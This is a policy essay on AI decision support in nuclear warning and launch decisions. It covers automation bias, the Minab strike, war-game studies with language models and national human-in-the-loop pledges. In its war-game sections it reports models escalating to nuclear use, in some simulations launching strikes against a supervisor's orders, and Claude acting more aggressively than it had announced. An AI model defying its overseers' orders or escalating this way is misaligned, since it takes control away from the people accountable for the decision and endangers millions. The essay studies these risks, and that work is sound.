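This request for proposals describes what the Pentagon wants, not what any product can do. It concerns space and missile threats in general, but detecting and characterising an attack is also the first of the five NC3 functions Hays lists. Software bought for missile defence could therefore also supply information to nuclear warning teams.

The evidence is thinner for software that forecasts nuclear attacks. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reports that Rhombus Power won a $200 million Air Force contract for an AI platform for strategic decisions. The article infers from contracts and commanders' statements that such software is coming to the nuclear arsenal to support "left of launch" operations, which use hacking, sabotage or strikes to stop enemy missiles before they take off. Nobody has documented such a deployment.

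AI can influence the nuclear system from outside it. An intelligence officer might use a language model to summarise reports of enemy troop movements, and a warning team might then read the summary during an alarm. The people in the launch conference might never learn that a model had selected which reports to mention. Shanahan therefore wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. He judged the models of 2025 too brittle and opaque for this kind of analysis, but agencies across the US government were already testing them for other work.

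### Six ways software frames a choice

Software can influence a launch decision even when it works correctly and has no authority to fire. Effective oversight requires causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions, and these four conditions help identify what the person deciding loses.

Sensors collect far more data than anyone could read in seven minutes, so software has to filter out most of it. If the software leaves out an analyst's doubts about a satellite, the president loses epistemic access to them and has no reason to suspect that anything is missing. The president also loses causal power if the software discards the track of a real missile, because nobody opens a conference and the president gets no chance to respond.

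Software also labels what it detects, and people further along the chain tend to reason from the label. Software could label the same radar track "missile launch" or "attack." For the Norwegian research rocket of 1995, "rocket launch" would have been a correct label, but "attack" would have been wrong. A label makes it harder for people to know what was detected because it hides the step between what a sensor measured and what a person or program concluded from it. It can also stay in a database long after the facts have changed.

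A numerical confidence score can depend heavily on assumptions that do not appear on the screen, even though it looks more exact than the ratings of no, medium or high confidence that American warning teams give now. In the earlier illustration, an alarm from one sensor raised the chance of an attack from 1 in 1,000 to about 50%. If engineers had set the starting chance at 1 in 100, the same alarm would have raised it to 91%. A president who saw only "91%" could not tell how much of it came from the sensor and how much from a guess about the enemy, which again weakens epistemic access. Scores may also weaken fitting intentions, because an official who wrongly overrides a score of 91% will have to explain why, while one who follows it can blame the software.

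Forecasts of an enemy's intentions are harder to check than reports of a launch, because the predicted event has not happened yet. The New Republic reports that Rhombus's software made about 32,000 predictions in 2023 and that 25,000 of them, or 78%, were accurate. That figure means little unless we know how difficult the predictions were, since a program that predicted "no nuclear attack tomorrow" every day would so far have been right every time. Suppose a program were right 78% of the time, both when an enemy was preparing an attack and when it was not. If the chance that an enemy was preparing an attack were 1 in 1,000, only about 1 in 280 of the program's attack forecasts would be correct.

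Acting on such a forecast can also prevent anyone from learning that it was wrong. If the United States bombed a missile base because software predicted a launch, nobody could find out whether the enemy would have fired. Even raising the alert level might provoke the preparations the program had predicted. Forecasting mainly weakens epistemic access, because the president has to act before there are facts to confirm or refute the forecast.

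Planners have long written the menus of options that presidents choose from. If a program generates and ranks the options instead, it needs a measure to rank them by. Waiting destroys no enemy missiles, so it comes last if the program ranks options by how many missiles each would destroy. It could come first if the program ranks them by expected deaths and a false alarm is likely. The president sees the ranking but may never see the measure behind it. A menu that omits waiting weakens the president's causal power, because the president can still refuse every option but cannot easily start a course of action that nobody has prepared. It may also weaken self-control if refusing feels like failing to answer.

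Finally, software can set the pace of the decision. A display that refreshed every two seconds could change 210 times in the seven minutes that Blair's timetable allows the president. Frequent updates do no harm if they let people stop asking for news and think. But they weaken self-control if people feel they must respond to each one, and they weaken epistemic access if the assessment changes faster than anyone can ask why. A countdown can have a similar effect, especially if it shows when the silos will be lost but not when the next sensor data will arrive.

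### One order, two screens

These choices about display can matter even when the facts and the order stay the same. In a hypothetical crisis, the United States has been fighting a conventional war against a nuclear-armed enemy for two weeks. At minute one, infrared satellites detect what look like twelve missile launches. One of the satellites gave faulty readings two days ago. The enemy's submarines have left port, as they might before an attack, but its leader is giving a speech in the capital with most of his cabinet in the front row. At minute thirteen, ground radars detect twelve objects heading for the American missile silos. At minute sixteen, the president orders a strike on the enemy's missile bases and authenticates the order with her code.

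The table describes two screens she might have been looking at.

| | Open screen | Closed screen |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor evidence | Satellites and radars in separate rows, with the recent fault marked | One combined picture of the attack |
| Assessment at minute four | One team of analysts puts the chance of an attack at 70%, another at 30% | "Attack: 91%" |
| Wider context | The submarines and the speech, listed side by side | Included in the score but not shown |
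| Options | Wait for the radars, ride out the attack, or one of three strikes | Three strikes in ranked order |
| Time | When the radars will report, and which forces would survive if she waited | Countdown to the loss of the silos |

With the open screen, she notices the satellite fault and the disagreement between the teams, and chooses to wait for the radars. She asks whether the radars and satellites share any software, and an officer says they do not. When the radars show twelve objects, she concludes that the attack is real and picks the strike on the missile bases. With the closed screen, she watches the score rise from 91% to 99% and picks the same strike because it is at the top of the list.

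In both cases, the crews receive the same message. Only the president has the legal right to give the order, she gives it freely, and her refusal would have stopped it. A lawyer who examined the order and the authentication record would find no difference between the two cases.

Suppose instead that the radars detect nothing at minute thirteen because there are no missiles. On the open screen the radar row stays empty, and the president decides not to launch. On the closed screen the score falls only to 85%, because the software treats the missing radar tracks as a probable radar fault. She sees the same three strikes and orders the same one. She would therefore have launched with the closed screen whether or not the radars had detected anything, and the outcome depended on how engineers had programmed the software to interpret missing radar tracks. She had practical control only with the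 open screen, where the outcome depended on her own assessment.

These reactions are invented, and real presidents might behave differently. A sceptical president shown the closed screen could demand the radar data, and a frightened one shown the open screen could ignore everything except the twelve launches. The open screen also takes longer to read. With seven minutes and two teams of analysts contradicting each other, a president might freeze while a real attack came in.

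Defenders of the closed screen could also argue that it might lead to better decisions, because a president has little experience of interpreting satellite data. If she would wrongly believe 5 in 100 false warnings after reading the evidence herself, and the software would wrongly endorse only 1 in 100, following the software would make a wrongful launch less likely, even though she had less practical control. Whether that benefit justifies the loss of control depends on error rates that nobody can measure, because engineers have no record of real nuclear attacks to test the software on. The open screen at least gives someone a chance to notice when the software is wrong. It could also show the software's score, perhaps below the evidence so that she saw the evidence first.

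### How AI could help a leader

The case for AI in nuclear warning starts from weaknesses in the current system. Officers must interpret several kinds of data under great pressure, equipment fails, and presidents have very little time to decide. Software could plausibly help with each of these problems, but improvements in a command centre do not automatically give the president more control.

**Fewer false tracks** would make every remaining warning more credible. If software cut the sensor's false alarms in the earlier illustration to a tenth without missing more attacks, the chance that a crisis warning was right would rise from about 50% to 91%. Officers would also hold fewer unnecessary conferences and could give each one more attention. But if the software cut false alarms partly by rejecting unusual tracks, it might miss 10% of real attacks instead of 1%. The warnings that got through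 would still be about 90% reliable, so operators could easily overlook the tenfold rise in missed attacks. For the president to benefit, engineers would have to test the filter against new kinds of missile, which may not move like the old ones. She would also need to know what produced the 91%, because a more pessimistic guess about the enemy gave the same figure without any improvement in the sensor.

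Agahi describes a related check, in which software compares the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. This could help distinguish a missile from sunlight on clouds, the apparent cause of Petrov's false alarm. The comparison would not show why somebody had launched a real rocket, and Agahi acknowledges that AI may lack the political and military context to judge that.

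**Earlier warning** could come from faster analysis or from signs of preparation before a launch. Faster analysis can save only limited time, because the warning teams in Blair's timetable already report by minute four. If software cut their step to five seconds and everything else moved forward, the president would get almost ten minutes to decide instead of seven. She would gain this time only if officers could find and connect her sooner, which sensor software doesn't help with, and if nobody used the extra minutes to set an earlier deadline. Faster software also can't make a missile rise above a radar's horizon sooner, so the second kind of evidence, from radar, would arrive when it does now.

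Signs of preparation could give a leader hours or days of warning. They could also show that seemingly threatening activity is harmless. According to The New Republic, Rhombus officials told Politico that their software had helped calm a standoff between Pakistan and India. They said it had picked up movements at Pakistani bases that observers might have misread as nuclear preparations. This is a company's claim about its own product, but it describes a real benefit, because a leader who can rule out an attack has no reason to hurry. She would need to see the reasons behind the forecast to judge whether the activity had an innocent explanation.

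Shanahan warns that if AI could reliably find submarines at sea or missiles on trucks, the country that owned them might fear losing its ability to retaliate and have more reason to strike first. Better surveillance might therefore give an American president more information about an enemy while putting that enemy under pressure to act sooner.

**Detection of sensor faults** may be the most attractive use, because technical failures caused several past alarms. Agahi describes software that checks sensor readings for unusual patterns and warns operators when the equipment may be faulty. The software would have to check more than the sensors, because the chip that failed in June 1980 was in the equipment that passed on NORAD's results. It would also need to be separate from the software that produced the warning, or one error could corrupt both. The president would have to see its result next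 to the warning, because if the software just stopped using a suspect sensor, she would not know that part of the evidence was missing.

**More options** would help most in a slow crisis. An option that software wrote ten minutes earlier would not have had the legal review that prepared options get in advance, unless lawyers could review it in the time available. The options would also have to include waiting, described in enough detail for a president to choose it with confidence. Stanley McChrystal, a retired general who advises Rhombus, concedes that AI can make the situation clearer while making leaders' choices more complex. A president given twenty well-designed options could depend more on their ranking than one given three.

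All of these improvements could give a leader more time to think, either by saving minutes or, more importantly, by making it less risky to wait. A president who trusted the software to confirm that her submarines and communications were safe could let the deadline for launching silo-based missiles pass. But waiting is less risky only if the forces and communications would really survive, which software can report but not ensure.

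### Evidence from the Iran war

No one is publicly known to have used AI in a real nuclear crisis. The nearest evidence comes from conventional targeting in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. American planners used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026), which draws on reporting by Bloomberg and the Washington Post, says Maven helped generate and prioritise targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said people kept the final decision on what to attack and when.

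Staff took hours to prepare a list of proposed targets in earlier conflicts, and the Maven software helped cut much of that work to minutes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or more than one every 90 seconds.

One of them was an elementary school in the southern city of Minab, where two Tomahawk cruise missiles killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October 2026 that the Pentagon had not released its investigation. Most public knowledge of its findings comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg anonymously. In September, a UN fact-finding mission reported that the United States had failed to update its intelligence or confirm that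 the building was a military target, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*.

According to the officials, the error began years before anyone used Maven for this war. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* (2026) says satellite images showed walls between the school and the compound by 2017, and a football pitch and playground markings in 2018. An American analyst recorded the changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The UN mission adds that the United States had intelligence suggesting a senior Iranian commander was there, so the old label may not have been the only reason for the strike.

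Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, target planners, lawyers and commanders then reviewed the proposed target, and confidence in it remained high. If five reviewers had worked independently, each with a 50% chance of noticing that the site was a school, all five would have missed it only about 3% of the time. But each reviewer received the site already labeled as military, so their judgments were not independent. The team meant to look for risks to civilians might have questioned the label, but Central Command had reportedly cut that team from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the site.

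AI played a narrower part in this than many headlines suggest. Investigators reportedly concluded that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, these staff expected the system to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not. No public evidence shows that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school by itself. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and denies there is any evidence against its software.

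At Minab, software seems to have helped people act quickly on an old human mistake. The available evidence supports this account better than Agahi's use of the case to illustrate the danger of relying on AI-generated assessments without verifying the intelligence behind them. A paper list of targets could have contained the same error, although a slower campaign would have given reviewers more time to find it. The case is still relevant to nuclear warning because a wrong label survived many human checks even though images contradicting it had existed for years, and during a missile alarm the contradicting evidence might not exist until the thirteenth minute.

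The comparison is imperfect. Planners approved more than 1,000 targets in Iran within days, so each one got little attention, whereas a nuclear alarm would have the full attention of every senior officer on the call. But those officers would have only minutes to decide, and they could not learn from a first mistake before making a second.

After the strike, Palantir added tools to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target for reasons to reject it. A person familiar with them told Bloomberg that the tools had already found some anomalies. Software can therefore flag a questionable label as well as pass it on. But Central Command staff had trusted Maven to catch old intelligence before it had these tools, and reviewers may now feel even less need to look at the images themselves.

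## Do people correct the machines that advise them?

The Central Command staff who reportedly relied too heavily on Maven may have shown automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what it fails to flag. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice when following it would have been better, often after seeing the machine make one error.

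Anyone who supervises a machine has to avoid both accepting its wrong recommendations and overruling its correct ones. Suppose software gives a wrong recommendation in 5 of every 100 alarms. An officer catches three of the five errors but also overrules 10% of the correct recommendations. Together they are wrong about 11.5 times in 100 (2 + 9.5), more than twice as often as the software alone. To improve on the software while catching three errors, the officer would have to overrule fewer than 3 of the 95 correct recommendations.

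This arithmetic treats all errors as equally bad. In nuclear warning, believing a false alarm is worse than dismissing a real attack, because submarines could still retaliate after a real attack. A state might therefore want its officers to overrule attack warnings a little too often. The number of times people disagree with a machine does not show how well they correct it. A useful experiment has to give people both right and wrong advice, and count how often they reject the right advice and accept the wrong advice.

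### What experiments have found

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied both tendencies in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After giving a first answer, some received a recommendation from a human analyst or an AI system, which the researchers described as more or less competent. The researchers then recorded how often participants changed their answers.

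People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and how competent the adviser was said to be also affected how often people switched their answers.

These participants were untrained members of the public identifying aircraft in a survey, with nothing at stake. But the pattern is a reason for concern about senior officials, who may know enough about AI to want it without knowing where it fails. Pranay Vaddi, a former senior director for arms control at the National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that he could not keep up with a specialist on what AI can and cannot do for his own field, and that he thought this was largely true of others who work on nuclear policy.

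A more recent study comes much closer to a nuclear decision, though it was a workshop and not a controlled experiment. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes how groups of strategic analysts, former military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers worked through the same simulated nuclear crisis three times. The European Leadership Network, a network of present and former leaders that works on security, organised the workshop.

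In the first round, the groups had only diplomatic options, intelligence updates and their own discussion. The second round added deepfakes, AI-generated misinformation and cyber disruption. The third kept these and added warnings at points where bias might affect the decision, without recommending what to do.

The participants' trust in AI depended on whether it agreed with them. Groups treated output that matched their expectations as support, and one participant said, "It confirmed what we were already thinking". They tended to set aside output that contradicted them instead of investigating it. Few groups described asking what the model assumed or how they would notice an error in it. Participants also thought that graphs and confidence intervals made the output look more credible, and that a low predicted chance of war might tempt leaders to take more risks.

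Selective trust, which means trusting software only when it agrees with you, is different from automation bias. Suppose a president thinks an attack is 70% likely, and her software is right 90% of the time, whether or not there is an attack. If the software reports an attack, she should raise her estimate to about 95%. If it reports none, she should lower it to about 21%. A president with selective trust would raise her estimate to 95% if the software reported an attack but leave it at 70% if it reported none. The software could only make her more certain of an attack, so it could not correct her if she was mistaken in expecting one.

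The workshop is better evidence that selective trust can occur than of how often it does. Pogrebna and Paul give no error rates and do not report how many people took part or whether the warnings led to better decisions. Much of their evidence is participants' views on how real leaders might behave. Every group also did the rounds in the same order, so any improvement in the third could have come from practice.

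### Wrong output, misread output and no time to check

Military accidents show that trained operators can fail to correct a machine even when the stakes are high, and that trusting it too much is not the only reason.

On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait and killed both crew members. Patriot is a ground-based air defence system that can identify targets and fire at them automatically. Its software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. A British board of inquiry found that the aircraft's identification signal had probably failed and that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. The crew also lacked communications equipment that would have given them a fuller picture of the airspace. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably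 have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

The Patriot crew had reason not to wait, since a real anti-radiation missile would have been heading for their radar. The Army had also taught Patriot operators to trust the software, according to a 2005 finding by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon.

Ten days later, another Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre recounts that the system had shown a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the crew to ready the launchers, but the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, without anyone making a separate decision to shoot.

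The crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes made a different mistake on 3 July 1988, when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. They were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and took the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter diving towards them. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded a climbing aircraft with a civilian identification signal. Stress and the expectation of an attack seem to have led crew members to misread or misreport this data. The captain decided to fire less than four minutes after first hearing of a possible threat.

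The Vincennes incident is therefore a poor example of automation bias, because the crew would have avoided the mistake by believing their computer. It is not a clear case of algorithm aversion either, because they did not read the correct data and then reject it.

| Failure | Example | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| The machine's output is wrong | Patriot classifies a Tornado as a missile | Better software, or data from a separate source |
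| The output is correct but people misread it | The Vincennes crew report a climbing airliner as descending | A clearer display, or a reader who is not under attack |
| People have no time to check | The Patriot crew have about a minute | A longer deadline, or a safe way to wait |

A remedy for one failure can make another worse. Teaching operators to doubt their screens might have saved the Tornado, but it would not have helped the crew that shot down the airliner, whose screens were right. More time would probably have helped in both cases, because the Tornado's path would have changed and the airliner would have kept climbing. The nuclear warning officers of 1979 and 1980 had working sensors and several minutes to consult them. A president who believes she must launch before the silos are destroyed is closer to the position of the Patriot crew.

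### Early war games with language models

Correcting an adviser matters most when the adviser is likely to be wrong. Vaddi suggested to ChinaTalk that AI could recommend options during a nuclear war, for example by working out which targets other explosions had already destroyed. Researchers have tested the strategic judgement of language models mostly by having them play leaders instead of advisers.

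In an early study, Rivera and colleagues (2024) put five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, in charge of invented countries. Fujimoto and Benz report in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) that all five escalated. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but in rare cases most models took violent or nuclear actions that were hard to predict.

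The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with human national security experts in a US-China crisis scenario. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and highly sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario.

Those models are now several generations old, but newer ones have not been clearly safer. In a 2025 study summarised by Fujimoto and Benz, Xu and colleagues examined 12 later models, including o1 and Claude 3.5. They found that better reasoning did not remove the risk of catastrophic actions, and in some simulations models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

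### What Payne's 95% counts

Payne, a strategy professor at King's College London, used even newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total. The models led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

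On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it would do and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from thirty options, ranging from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Payne gave each option a number for his analysis, but the models received only verbal descriptions.

News reports of the study often quoted 95% but disagreed about what it meant. *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* (Tom's Hardware) says at least one model used a tactical nuclear weapon in 20 of the 21 games. *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* (King's College London) says the models threatened nuclear strikes in 95% of scenarios. *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* (Live Science) puts tactical nuclear use at about 75%.

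In one passage, Payne himself gives 95% as the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. In another, he gives it as the share with tactical nuclear use. Both can be true, since each figure leaves out one of the 21 games. The game without tactical use must be the one between two copies of GPT-5.2, which lasted 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling.

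The figure of about 75% may come from counting players instead of games. Each model took a side 14 times, counting both sides when it played itself. Claude crossed the threshold for tactical use 12 times, Gemini 11 times and GPT-5.2 nine times, for a total of 32 out of 42, or 76%.

The 95% figure may also overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons. Payne counts any action numbered 450 or higher as tactical use. Limited nuclear use is numbered 450, but threats to destroy cities or launch a final strike are numbered 850 and 950. A model that only made one of these threats would therefore seem to count as having used a tactical weapon. Payne mentions three cases of strategic threats without prior nuclear use. Some of those games may have included a nuclear strike later, so the correct figure could still be 95%.

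Accidents raise the totals too. The simulation sometimes replaced a nuclear-level choice with one up to three steps higher, to imitate technical failures and unauthorised actions. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, counts 46 such accidents and objects that the reported totals include them. The objection matters most for strategic nuclear war, which occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents turned two lesser choices by GPT-5.2 into strategic war. Payne explains this in the text, but his summary table lists strategic war in 14% of GPT-5.2's games and 7% of Gemini's.

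### Why the models escalated

The rules gave the models good reasons to escalate. On each turn, territory moved towards the side that had chosen the more aggressive action, and a side that gained enough territory won. The scenarios also included warnings that backing down would look weak. In one, both sides were told that whoever struck first would probably survive, and that success required "decisive nuclear action".

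These rules make it harder to interpret another widely reported result, that the models never used any of their eight options for concession or withdrawal. The mildest action they took was returning their forces to the starting line, which accounted for 6.9% of choices. A player trying to win this game had little reason to give up territory, whether or not the models are "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold", as Payne says in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026).

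The effect of deadlines is more relevant to nuclear warning. Without a stated deadline, GPT-5.2 reached the threshold for tactical nuclear use in only 17% of games and lost to every other model. With deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, it reached the threshold in every game and won 75% of them. Near the end of one game, its reasoning was that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but "the alternative is certain strategic defeat".

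Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios, because the games with deadlines also had different stories. The result still suggests that testing a model in a slow crisis would not show how it behaves in a fast one. A president's military advisers might face a similar problem if they approved software after trials without time pressure and then used it under a deadline.

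No people played these games, so the results cannot show whether the models were more aggressive than human leaders would have been. The human teams in the earlier war games on hacking are a poor comparison, because they played by different rules and had a different goal. Payne also warns that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions, and that newer models may behave differently.

### Playing a leader and advising one

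Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. When a model plays a leader, the simulation carries out the action it chooses, but a person who receives a model's advice can ask for the evidence, request another option or refuse.

The two roles also involve different instructions. Payne's models played leaders with personalities, including a premier known for bravado and a high tolerance for risk. A military adviser might instead be asked to list the arguments against a strike or estimate the deaths it would cause. The same model might or might not recommend restraint in that role. We therefore cannot infer how often the models would recommend nuclear use from how often they chose it in these games.

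The models' predictions are closer to advice, because a president might well ask what the enemy will do next. Claude's forecasts were within 50 points of the opponent's actual move 66% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.2 and 51% for Gemini. This standard is easier to meet when the fighting is conventional, because a diplomatic protest and a border incursion are fewer than 50 points apart. Most neighbouring nuclear options are at least 75 points apart, so a forecast of a nuclear move usually has to be exactly right to meet the standard.

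Some of the worst prediction errors came at the decisive moment. In a game with a 20-turn limit, GPT-5.2 had repeatedly threatened more than it carried out. On turn 19, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would again avoid nuclear weapons and launch an all-out conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead chose a campaign of several nuclear strikes, which an accident then turned into strategic nuclear war.

If Gemini had been advising a human leader, its earlier successes would have made this forecast more persuasive. Automation bias is especially hard to avoid here because trusting an adviser with a good record is usually sensible. The leader would have needed to notice that the approaching deadline had changed the opponent's incentives and made its past behaviour a less reliable guide to what it would do next.

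The models also deceived their opponents. When Claude chose actions in the range from 200 to 500, which includes nuclear threats and limited nuclear use, 70% of them were more aggressive than it had announced. But the rules allowed bluffing and the target was an enemy, so this is not evidence that Claude would mislead a president it was advising.

The models' failure to make any concessions could matter more. If a model had the same tendency when drafting options, it might leave out concessions or describe them less fully than attacks, and a president might not notice what was missing. Researchers could test how much the tendency depends on the model's role by giving one model the same crisis three times, asking it first to play the leader, then to advise the leader, and then to write the list of options, and comparing its answers.

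*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, argues that AI would do most for stability by helping leaders explore how a crisis might unfold. Planners could do this months ahead, leaving time to find the model's mistakes. But simulated games cannot replace games with people. According to War on the Rocks, war games produce human data because players bring their own professional beliefs, careers and attitudes to risk. Games between models might reveal an escalation path that planners had missed, but they would not show whether a frightened president would take it.

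### How far the results apply to a president

A president would probably hear the software's conclusion from a general, after warning officers had read it. A president who accepted a wrong conclusion might be deferring to the general, with any automation bias having occurred earlier. The Patriot and Vincennes cases are therefore better evidence about warning teams than about heads of state.

Warning officers also see harmless detections often enough to learn how their equipment fails. Petrov doubted his alarm partly because he did not fully trust the new satellites. A president, by contrast, might face only one serious alarm in a term and have no record of the software's past mistakes. The high stakes could make the president more sceptical of a machine, or more willing to follow any advice that seemed certain.

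None of these studies measured whether people correct an AI adviser's mistakes in a nuclear crisis. Horowitz and Kahn's participants had an AI adviser but did not face a nuclear crisis. The Nuclear Biscuit simulation includes a crisis but no software adviser whose mistakes players could correct. Pogrebna and Paul combined people, AI and a nuclear crisis but did not measure errors. Payne measured a great deal but had no human players.

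The missing experiment would put former officials and experienced officers in a realistic launch conference with software that assesses whether an attack is real and is sometimes wrong. Researchers would randomly vary whether the attack was real, whether the software's assessment was correct, how many minutes remained and whether participants could see the sensor data behind the assessment. They would then count how many wrong assessments participants corrected and how many correct ones they overturned. Some participants should hear the assessment from a general instead of reading it on a screen.

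Recruiting enough people would be difficult. Suppose participants corrected 70% of the software's errors when they could see the sensor data and 50% when they could not. Researchers would need about 90 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, and each person would have to face a case in which the software was wrong. Testing both displays with a long and a short deadline would require four groups, or about 360 people, roughly three times the number of members of parliament in the study of automated threats. Giving each person several alarms would reduce the number of people needed, but participants who caught one error would then be looking for others.

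Strategic Command could collect some of this evidence by occasionally inserting a wrong software verdict into its regular exercises and recording who noticed. That would test the officers who brief the president, but it would test the president only if he or she took part.

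## What does the promise of a human in the loop cover, and what would strengthen it?

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly promised to keep people in control, though nobody has measured how often people would correct an AI adviser during a nuclear alarm. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet last reviewed in July 2026, collects the seven states' statements and lists none by Israel or North Korea. Some of the promises cover only the leader's decision, while others also cover the information the leader receives and the steps that carry out the order.

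### What each government has promised

Several of these statements come from reports to the review conferences of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises five states as nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France.

| Statement | Key words | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | A human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use | Information, decision and execution |
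| US, British and French paper for the NPT conference, August 2022 | "Human control and involvement" for "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use | Information, decision and execution |
| Section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal 2025 | AI "should not compromise" the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution" of the president's decisions | Execution |
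| US report to the NPT conference, May 2026 | "In all cases", a human in the loop for "informing and executing" the president's decisions | Information, decision and execution |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision |
| Chinese white paper, November 2025 | People take "ultimate responsibility", with weapons "under human control to prevent unauthorized actions" | Responsibility and the weapons |
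| Russian report to the NPT conference, 2026 (machine translation) | "Human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Unclear, but potentially everything |
| British AI strategy for defence, June 2022 | "Human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | Political control of the weapons |
| French report to the NPT conference, 2026 | Refers back to the joint paper of August 2022 | Information, decision and execution |
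| Indian statement in Geneva, February 2026 | "Decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Decisions, not only about use |
| Pakistani reply to a UN resolution on military AI | Supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | Decisions on use |

In Blair's timetable, the president decides between minutes ten and seventeen, so a promise about "the decision to use nuclear weapons" covers seven minutes. Adding "informing" extends the promise back to minute one, when satellites detect a launch and people or software start to interpret the data, and adding "executing" extends it to minute twenty-seven, when the last silo missiles leave. A state could keep the narrower promise even if software did all the work before minute ten.

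The American texts also differ. The 2022 review required a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the decision, which suggests a person at every critical step. The 2026 report drops those words and adds "in all cases", so an official could argue that one person anywhere in the warning process would be enough. The change may mean nothing, and the Arms Control Association treats the report as a reaffirmation of the earlier policy.

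A president can revise both of those documents without Congress, but not section 1638, which is law. Its phrase "positive human actions" implies that someone must act before a launch goes ahead, so silence would not count as consent. But the phrase applies to carrying out the president's decision, not to informing it, and the section's wording, "should not compromise," is weaker than a ban.

In China's white paper, the purpose of human control is to prevent "unauthorized actions". That purpose does not cover a leader who orders a launch because of a false warning, since the leader has full authority to do so. Russia's statement is the only one in the table that mentions judgement. Yet Russia has also opposed putting "meaningful human control" and similar terms into international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define them.

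India's wording became narrower during 2026. In October its delegate told a UN committee that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). He also acknowledged that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions". Pakistan's position is broader than the table suggests, because it joined the United States, Britain and France in endorsing the outcome document of a 2024 summit in South Korea. That document used the "informing and executing" wording.

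The next table applies the three main formulas to four invented systems.

| System | "The decision to use" | "Positive human actions in execution" | "All actions critical to informing and executing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The president switches on software that later sends a launch order by itself, and crews turn the keys | Disputed, since the president chose in advance | Arguably kept, since crews act | Broken |
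| Software gives the president a score and ranked options that no officer has examined | Kept | Kept | Broken, if interpreting the data is a critical action |
| An officer reads the same score and passes it on | Kept | Kept | Kept on paper |
| An officer checks the score against the sensor data and can reject it | Kept | Kept | Kept |

The wider formula rules out more, but it does not distinguish an officer who checks a score from one who only forwards it. None of the texts specifies what the officer must know, how much time the officer needs or what would count as a real opportunity to object. Under an American military definition from 2012, a weapon has a human in the loop if an operator must select and authorise specific targets, which the operator can do without looking at any evidence.

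A government could close part of this gap by promising a procedure, such as having a warning officer examine data from two kinds of sensor before any software assessment reaches the president. This would also partly answer Russia's complaint about undefined terms, because it is easier to tell whether an officer looked at radar data than whether control was "meaningful".

In spring 2026, while American forces were fighting Iran, a false intelligence report produced by AI nearly "started a war" with China, according to War on the Rocks (2026). The article gives few details, so it is hard to judge how close the two countries came to war. But if the account is right, people still had the authority to decide, and the narrower promise would not have kept the false report from reaching them.

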